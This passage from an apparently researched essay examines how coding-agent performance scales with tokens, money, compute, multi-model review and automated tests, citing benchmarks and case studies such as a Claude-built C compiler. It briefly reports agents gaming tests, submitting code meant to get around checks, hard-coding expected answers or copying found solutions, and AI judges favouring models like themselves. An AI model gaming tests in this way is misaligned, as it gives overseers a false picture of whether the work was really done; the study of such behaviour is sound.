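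On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of runs without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% ran out of tokens. So most of these agents never used the larger budget. The single Codex agent that Lyu and colleagues tested also stopped too early until they told it to explore the original program first. Some plateaus may therefore disappear with a better harness or better instructions.

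Letting agents submit again helped much more than the last 14 million tokens did. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the success rate by about 14 points, nearly all of it within three or four submissions. Agents that were never told whether they were right still gained about 13 points. The study counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct. This would normally overstate the benefit, but on this benchmark agents tended to keep a correct answer once they found it.

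On TerminalBench, agents that were told whether they were right needed five submissions to get 90% of their total gain, while agents without feedback needed fourteen.

McFadyen and colleagues also estimated the effect of splitting one long run's tokens among ten independent runs. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeded was 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 67.3% for the single run, and 72.0% on TerminalBench, compared with 65.7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten runs did better only with a combined budget of at least 23 million tokens. With less, each run was too short to make much progress.

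Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long run than with ten short ones. The newest models are getting better at using a long run, which helps people who want to give an agent a large job and leave it alone. But the harness compacted the context in every run, so the study can't show how much of this depends on good summaries.

### When long runs go wrong

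Results on larger projects are less encouraging. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 jobs, each estimated to take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. They include building a C compiler, rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in Rust, and recreating products such as Slack and Excel. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness attempted every job five times, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination passed more than 30% of the time.

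The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest was history that the harness resent at each step, so a large token count can represent little new work.

Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each job by token use. The 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3% of the time. When agents had to convert a robotics program from one machine-learning framework to another, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens, while failed runs used a median of 9 million.

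Many of the long runs repeated the same steps, and one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, 42% of the runs with the least repetition passed, against 3% of those with the most. Desai and colleagues ran seven of the models with Terminus 2, an open-source harness. It summarised the agent's history in 71 of the graded runs, and none of those passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without a summary.

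We can't conclude from this ranking that smaller budgets would have helped. Nobody assigned the number of tokens at random, and getting stuck causes an agent to use more of them. The ranking also combines harnesses that differ widely in token use. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

The time limits may also have hurt performance. Agents had between two and ten hours, and 31% of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified were timeouts. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours to rebuild gotree, so it would have run out of time under any SWE-Marathon limit. But the most common failure was code that did not work, at 42%, and almost all the classified failures showed signs that the agent had not tested its work properly. When an agent submits broken code with most of its budget left, better checks would help more than a bigger budget.

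Agents used some of their tokens to cheat. In about 10% of runs (26% with GPT-5.5), the agent submitted code that tried to get around the tests instead of doing the task. None of the cheating attempts that Desai and colleagues identified passed.

Anthropic found a much stronger link between tokens and success in a different kind of work, web research. In 2025 it described a system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance. This figure measures how well token use predicted performance, not how much an extra million tokens would improve it.

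The difference from SWE-Marathon is not very surprising. Each extra page an agent reads is another chance to find an obscure fact, but if it has misunderstood how a program should work, writing more code may only make the mistake harder to find. Anthropic itself warned that most coding jobs have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. It found that upgrading to a newer model improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget.

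### Better models for the same money

The same seems to be true of coding. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, ran several models three times on each of 21 coding tasks. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of its 63 runs for a total of $146. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 for $120, and Fable 5.1 in 58 for $75. Switching from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have cut the bill by almost half without reducing the number of successful runs.

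Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark that grades the quality of code as well as its correctness. Each model produced a good solution to 33 tasks. Their output tokens cost an average of $2.98, $1.80 and $0.99 respectively, so GPT-5.6 Sol matched Fable 5 for about a third of the cost.

At least one of the three models solved 55 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of them. Running all three would have cost $5.77 in output tokens per task and produced good solutions to 55 tasks instead of 33, provided that someone could tell which solutions were good. Part of this gain comes from making three attempts, and three attempts by the same model would also have solved more than 33. Still, the small overlap suggests that running a second model may be a better use of money than running the first one again.

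In a team of agents, the choice of model can matter even more. Cursor's most expensive SQLite run cost about eight times as much as its cheapest, and both eventually passed every test.

### Cheaper results, larger bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, including on software engineering benchmarks. At that rate, the $251 gotree run would cost $25 to $50 a year later.

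Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate an even faster fall, 13-fold a year, but their estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of coding may be falling almost as fast. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, often fell more than a hundredfold in two years.

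The cost of a given level of ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to about 5-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company that wants the newest ability immediately therefore pays much more than one that waits a few months.

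These estimates all track the cost of a fixed result, which falls when tokens get cheaper or when a better model needs fewer tokens or attempts. They don't imply that the best model's tokens cost a tenth as much each year. Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in mid-2026, and Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 later that year.

Users also tend to spend the savings on harder work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much recent benchmark progress came from using more expensive models. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about four points but used significantly more tokens and money. On MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

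The cost of a given job can fall quickly while a company's total bill rises. If last year's work becomes 90% cheaper, the same budget can pay for ten times as many jobs, or for longer runs on jobs that used to be impossible. For someone who believes in scaling, this is a strong reason to expect today's expensive agent teams to become ordinary. But for jobs where the success rate has flattened, cheaper tokens reduce the cost of failed runs without making success more likely.

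### Are there enough chips?

Agents also need computing power, which takes time to build. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using leading models (summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Running 24 hours a day, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheap models, the same chips could run nearly 2 billion agents.

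Even 30 million agents would be enough for 15,000 teams as large as the one that wrote Cursor's browser. In practice there would be fewer, because the same chips are also needed to run chatbots, make images and train new models. An hour of an agent's time is also less useful than an hour of a person's if the agent spends it repeating the same tool call.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, which means it grows about 2.5 times a year. If total capacity grew at the same rate, it would take about two and a half years to increase tenfold. One company can raise its token budget tenfold immediately, but the whole software industry can't do so within a year unless agents also start to need less computing power per token.

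Paying for this growth is becoming harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) predicted in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year. They would then need savings, loans or outside investors to keep building at that pace, and the price of tokens would depend partly on how long those investors would wait for a return.

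## Whether model instances can check each other's work

SWE-Marathon showed that agents that fail a long job have often not tested their work properly. Proponents of scaling would have a second agent look for the first one's mistakes, and add a third if two are not enough. This works only if a model can recognise mistakes it would make itself, and if several reviewers catch more mistakes than one does.

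### When checking is easier than writing

A program has to work on every input, but a reviewer can reject it after finding one input where it fails. The reviewer can also focus on one question, such as whether a stranger could open a customer's invoice, while the author has to think about everything at once.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could recognise security flaws in their own code. The study took 89 model-written programs that Z3, a theorem prover, had proved vulnerable, and gave each one back to the model that wrote it for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they could often spot their own mistakes. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%.

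Approving a program is harder than rejecting it, because the reviewer has to rule out every fault instead of finding one. It is even harder when the reviewer can't see the fault from the code alone. For example, the furniture shop has no rule for partial returns, so a reviewer can confirm that its refund code runs but not that it is correct.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,800 past code changes that had each introduced a known bug. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required reading other files, knowing the project or running the program. Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

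Sometimes the author's explanation of a change misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both said what the condition was supposed to do.

### Ways to arrange the checking

In the simplest arrangement, one instance writes the code and another comments on it or corrects it. A separate instance can also write tests from the specification without seeing the code, so that the tests don't copy the code's mistakes, though both instances can still misread the specification in the same way. An instance acting as a judge can score finished work, as in StrongDM's factory, or pick the best of several versions. Instances can also debate, criticising each other's answers and revising their own, or vote by giving separate verdicts.

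Debate can put agents under pressure to agree, which separate verdicts avoid. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents estimating the probabilities of events. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. These are single cases from forecasting, but a coding team that passes work from planner to worker to reviewer could fail in the same way.

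*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Verification problems accounted for 23.5% of failures: teams stopped too early (6.2%), skipped or did not finish a check (8.2%), or checked incorrectly (9.1%). The rest came from the system's design or from poor coordination between agents.

Better checking could help more than the 23.5% figure implies, because a good final check would also catch some faults that began elsewhere. Many of the checks that Cemri and colleagues saw were superficial. Adding a check that compared the result with the high-level goal improved success by 15.6%. The models they studied were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

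Lin says that some review agents in Cursor's rebuilt harness received a worker's full transcript, others saw only its output, and others saw only the codebase. Some of the reviewers ran on different models from the workers.

A reviewer that sees the worker's transcript can tell that the worker skipped a test, but it also sees the worker's reasons for thinking the code is fine, which may persuade it. A reviewer that sees only the output has to judge it without those reasons. One that sees only the codebase doesn't know what the latest change was for, but it may notice that the project now has three copies of the same component.

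Lin claims that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers who make different errors catch more problems together than any one of them does alone. He says review costs far less than the work it examines, and he suspects that it contributed a lot to the quality of the runs. Cursor did not measure the effect of review separately.

### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of defects, and the reviewers' misses are independent. Five reviewers then leave 0.3⁵ of the defects, or 0.24%. Now suppose that one defect in ten is invisible to all of them, perhaps because they share a false belief about how a payment service handles time zones. The share of defects that remains is

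missed = b + (1 − b) · (1 − d)^n

where b is the share that no reviewer can see, d is each reviewer's chance of catching a defect that they can see, and n is the number of reviewers. With b at 10% and d at 70%, five reviewers leave 10.2%, and a hundred leave 10%.

It is easy to overlook b when only one reviewer has checked the work. In this example, a single reviewer catches 63% of all defects. Someone who measured that figure and assumed independent errors would expect five reviewers together to miss 0.7% of defects, about one-fifteenth of the share they actually miss.

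Different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

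Highly accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of shared errors has to remove that agreement. A basic version is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to take account of which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

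Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But when those two models answered the same questions as multiple choice, the Llama model scored higher (51% against 41%).

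Collecting more verdicts from AI judges helps on some tasks but not others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined 11,015 wrong answers to a set of maths problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On hard science questions, the majority vote cut that share by a quarter, and it raised a system's success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 candidate answers to choose from.

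None of these tests involved code. But according to the same paper, 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, about one in 20, had gone unsolved by all 175 agent systems with published results, though an issue with a faulty test would also go unsolved. The figure measures only whether systems can write fixes, and a model may recognise a good fix that it could not have written.

### What AI reviewers catch

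Yang and colleagues provide the most informative measurements on code. They took bugs that had been fixed in 98 public projects and traced each one to the change that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people found the rest later. The researchers then had an agent review each change without telling it that there was a bug. A panel of three models judged whether any of the agent's top five comments identified the bug.

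Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 71.9% of the bugs at about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, the Claude model from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Results fell by up to 25.5 points on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have done worse because their training data didn't include the private code.

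These figures can't measure the size of the shared blind spot, because the benchmark includes only bugs that someone noticed. They also leave out false alarms, because a mistaken comment lowers an agent's score only if it pushes the real bug out of the top five.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports both how many defects agents catch and how many of their comments are useful. Its 174 test cases come from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. A comment counts as useful if it identifies that defect or makes another valid suggestion, so the remaining comments are a rough measure of false alarms. The best agents found about a third of the defects. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and simpler harnesses than those in the study by Yang and colleagues, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

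The share of a reviewer's comments that are useful can differ widely from the share of known defects it finds. Of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, 78% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by whether its comments made sense would have thought it was a good reviewer. GPT-5-mini found as many defects as GPT-5.2, but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

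*CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, describes the trade-off behind such results. An agent that comments only when it is sure misses serious defects, but reporting every suspicion gives developers too many unhelpful comments to sort through. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

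A team of agents that works unattended has to accept or reject each change itself. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Some patches were wrong but looked plausible. At every level of reasoning effort, the models wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. All three accepted fewer wrong patches when they used more effort. The grading may explain some of these errors, because the study's strict tests could fail a patch that most reviewers would consider acceptable.

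### When a review makes the code worse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage a reviewer can do. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 drafted solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer that could not run code then read each draft and submitted either the same program or a revised one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Cost per problem |
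|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 substantially improved its own drafts, which shows that a second instance of the same model can catch many of the first one's errors. But GPT-5.5 made Opus 4.7's drafts worse. When most drafts are already correct, a reviewer has few errors to repair and many working programs it could break. Opus 4.7 broke about 6% of GPT-5.5's correct drafts. A reviewer that broke Opus 4.7's correct drafts at the same rate would break about six, and would have to repair six of the ten incorrect ones to make up for it.

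Opus 4.7 working alone solved more problems than any pair in which GPT-5.5 wrote the draft. It cost $0.23 per problem, about half as much as the best of those pairs, so money was better spent here on a better writer than on adding a reviewer. In a real project, a team could prevent some of the damage by running its tests on the reviewer's version and discarding that version if it broke something.

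### A ceiling on repeated attempts

A reviewer that accepts some wrong programs also limits what a team can gain by trying again. Suppose an agent keeps writing programs until the verifier accepts one. The chance that the accepted program is correct is

ceiling = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, a is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct program, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Take a weak model that is right 10% of the time and a verifier that accepts all correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 10 correct programs and 9 wrong ones, so the result is correct about 53% of the time. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they do not raise this ceiling. A model that is right 60% of the time does better with one attempt and no verifier.

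Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with much more thorough tests. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

When Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the checks, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten. Tasks on which several attempts have failed tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

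Better models write fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones are harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the original tests for one of the same task sets accepted about 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A team that switches to a better model for writing code therefore can't assume that its verifier is still as reliable.

Requiring a second reviewer's approval can raise the ceiling, but how much depends on how often the two reviewers make the same mistakes. In the example above, adding an equally accurate reviewer with independent errors would reduce f from 10% to 1% and raise the ceiling from 53% to 92%. If the second reviewer instead approves half the wrong programs that the first approves, f falls only to 5% and the ceiling rises only to 69%. Both calculations assume that the reviewers still accept every correct program.

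### Making the reviewers less alike

Defenders of agent teams can reply that developers choose how similar their reviewers are. Trammell concedes that instances of today's models are far less varied than a human team and share most of their biases. His example is quantum mechanics, which he thinks may have moved faster with Einstein and Bohr disagreeing than it would have with a hundred copies of Einstein. But he expects further training, and letting instances keep learning from different experiences, to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. He gives no measurements to support this prediction.

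Teams can already use models from different developers as reviewers, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reviewed Opus 4.6's work no better than Opus 4.6 did. Song also had to exclude one set of reviews because its records were unreliable.

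Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs. Three separate Sol reviews merged by another agent caught 60.8%, and merged reviews from three different models caught 59.8%. Five Sol reviews caught 62.0% and cost about 5.5 times as much as one.

If three reviews had each independently caught 57.3% of the problems, together they would have caught 92%. The merging agent may have caused some of the shortfall by discarding valid comments. A single Sol reviewer caught nearly 63% when asked for a more complete list of problems, at slightly lower cost than the ordinary review, so one reviewer with a better prompt did at least as well as five.

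Giving reviewers different information may be more promising than changing the model, but hiding the author's reasoning from them has not clearly helped so far. Song had Opus 4.6 review work in the session that produced it and in a fresh session. The fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and the same-session reviews 27.1% on a scale that combines errors found with the accuracy of the comments, but the difference was not significant.

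Running a program gives a reviewer evidence that reading the code can't. Most of the agents that Yang and colleagues observed rarely ran the program, and they executed code of any kind in only 8% of their turns. Opus 5 ran programs somewhat more often than the GPT models and found a few bugs that others missed. While reviewing a change to Git Extensions, it installed the developer tools it needed, built part of the project and proved that the finished program lacked a required library. Five agents that read only the changed lines could all have missed this.

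People also make different errors from agents. In the same study, human reviewers were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Opus 5 and the original human reviewers together caught 82.1% of the bugs, 10 percentage points more than Opus 5 alone. But human review takes developers' time, which agent teams are supposed to save.

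## How far success depends on cheap and reliable tests

A test that runs the program and compares its output with a known answer can catch a fault that every reviewer overlooks, however many reviewers there are, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A team of Claude instances at Anthropic relied heavily on such tests when it wrote a C compiler in early 2026. The team stopped making progress when one test covered too much code at once.

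### A compiler built against tests

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler. They read 2 billion tokens and generated 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line.

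The harness was very simple, with no planner and no way for agents to message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and whenever it finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context window. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared folder. This file locked the task, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git rejected the second claim and that agent picked another. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, submitted its own and removed the file. Locks had failed in Cursor's first browser experiments, but those used a single lock for the whole task list. In Carlini's system, a lock that an agent forgot to remove would have blocked only one task.

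Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and on how agents received the results. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made and wrote new tests to catch them. Tests printed only a few lines, because long output would fill the context window. Agents would spend hours running tests, so the harness had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect when its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

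While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so the agents could no longer divide the work this way. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

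Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established open-source compiler already known to compile the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the agent recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Halving the candidates each round finds a single faulty file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. Because the selections were random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler had processed two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

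This change did not alter the agents or their goal. The agents could already fix bugs, but they could not tell from a test of the whole kernel where to look. The solution also depended on GCC, and the $20,000 does not include the decades of human work that went into GCC and the test suites.

### What tests could not fix

The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiled the databases SQLite and Postgres and the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But it was not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, and some of its weaknesses had little to do with missing tests.

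The programs Claude's compiler produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Speed is easy to measure, and Carlini had made one agent responsible for efficient output. On some processors, Linux also needs start-up code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, and the agents never got it under the limit, so they had the compiler call GCC for that step. File size is easy to measure reliably, so the limit here was the model's ability, not the quality of the tests.

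Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so Carlini added a system that tested changes more strictly. Even so, he judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. He tried hard to fix several of its weaknesses, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke working code.

He had set earlier Claude models the same task. Most versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a functioning compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Good tests made a long unattended run possible, but how far it got depended heavily on the model.

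### When mistakes become recoverable

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, offers a general explanation for successes like the compiler ("SWE" stands for software engineering). A task is easy to verify if an agent can check the result itself quickly, cheaply and reliably. The agent can then write a test suite, run its program, fix what fails and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. Different agents can write separate sets of tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding does not affect all the tests. The agents still make bad decisions, but they usually notice them and can correct them.

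A small change to the chain formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at a fraction q of its steps and later finds and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of success is approximately

n = ln 2 / (q · (1 − r))

If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, it can manage a job of about 69 steps. If it repairs 95% of its mistakes, it can manage nearly 1,400 steps, or 20 times as many. Raising the repair rate from 95% to 97.5% doubles that length, and raising it to 98.75% doubles it again. This resembles Greenblatt's argument that time horizons on these tasks should grow faster and faster as models get better at recovering from errors. But if the tests can't reveal 5% of the mistakes, extra tokens will not push the repair rate past 95%.

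Greenblatt estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks than on METR's tasks, provided the work needs no new ideas. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and he considers a factor well over 100 plausible. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so 20 times that would be 240 hours, or six working weeks. Multiplying the ends of METR's confidence interval by 20 gives a range from under three weeks to about eight months. Greenblatt's range for March 2026 was between a month and several years, at a cost similar to a person's. He expects the horizon at 90% success to be far shorter.

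These figures are judgements based on a few demonstrations, including Carlini's compiler. Epoch AI's later MirrorCode results fit them reasonably well, since Opus 4.7 passed all but one test when rebuilding a program that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Greenblatt thinks time horizons on AI companies' ordinary internal tasks are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. If so, easy-to-verify tasks would have horizons 40 to 60 times as long as ordinary internal tasks. In Naam's comparison, the gap between benchmarks and internal work was much larger, though it used horizons at an 80% success rate.

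### Months of work, and a week of ideas

Greenblatt also ran experiments with a harness he wrote. He gave it two easy-to-verify software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. He estimated that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. He does not say what the programs were, so nobody else can check his estimates.

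The runs needed some human help. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance, much of which he could reuse. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to clean up their code. He had to tell them to keep working too, because they tended to declare themselves finished before trying any serious improvement. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, because many of the agents' mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

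He then gave the same setup a problem from AI research. The result was again easy to check, but the agents had to improve a system that people had already optimised. They made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas and at deciding how long to spend on each, and mostly made small adjustments. Comparing the two kinds of task suggests that tests help much less when the next step requires a good idea.

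Poor judgement was an even bigger problem in Greenblatt's attempts to automate AI safety research. Agents could complete relatively straightforward pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, but they made poor choices or treated a result as good when it was not. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which meant paying for a lot of low-value work.

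These experiments changed his mind about harnesses, which he had thought mattered very little in 2025. He now considers them quite important for jobs that fill at least a third of a model's context window. But he does not think a better harness would close most of the gap between METR's tasks and easy-to-verify ones. He thinks the models have reached real limits on METR's remaining unsolved tasks.

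### Easy to check or easy to delegate?

Tasks with good automatic tests are often also easy to delegate. If a company has written down exactly what a program must do, it can give the job to a contractor who knows nothing else about the company. Agents may do well on these tasks because the work requires so little background. If so, the tests matter less than Greenblatt believes.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take tasks from a company's private code and give agents runnable tests, a thorough briefing on the project, both or neither. The tests should help a lot even without the briefing if success depends mainly on checking, but the briefing should help more than the tests if it depends mainly on background knowledge.

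Some evidence already supports Greenblatt's explanation. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so METR's tasks don't need much background either. Background is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 20-fold gap. Carlini's agents also knew no more about Linux after he introduced the GCC test, but they could then make progress.

The study by McFadyen and colleagues gives less support to Greenblatt's view. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting helped agents almost as much without feedback from the harness as with it. But those tasks are much shorter than writing a compiler, and an agent can often test a small fix itself.

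Background knowledge of the code probably explains more of the gap between METR's tasks and a company's own work. Outside contractors were much slower on METR's code than the people who maintained it. An agent new to the code may have the same disadvantage, and a test suite would give it only part of what the maintainers know.

### Code that passes and code people would accept

Agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. For example, they may hard-code the expected answers for the tested inputs or find someone else's solution. Even a solution that avoids these shortcuts and passes every test may not be good enough to use.

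METR measured this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well behind the leading models of late 2026. METR used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests. METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the human solution online.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One had a fault in its core functionality that the maintainers' tests had missed.

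METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. By these estimates, attempts that passed needed only about 22 minutes less work than those that failed. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

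A harness could easily prevent some of these faults by checking formatting and prompting the agent to write documentation. METR also used a basic harness and chose mature projects with unusually high standards. The result shows how misleading test scores could be in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how many of a current model's changes a maintainer would reject.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests newer models on this question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they maintain and defined what would make a change acceptable. Their criteria cover correctness, style, tests and whether the change stays within the scope of the request. A solution scores zero if it fails a blocker, which is a criterion that a change must meet before a maintainer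 would merge it. Other solutions get a weighted score on the remaining criteria.

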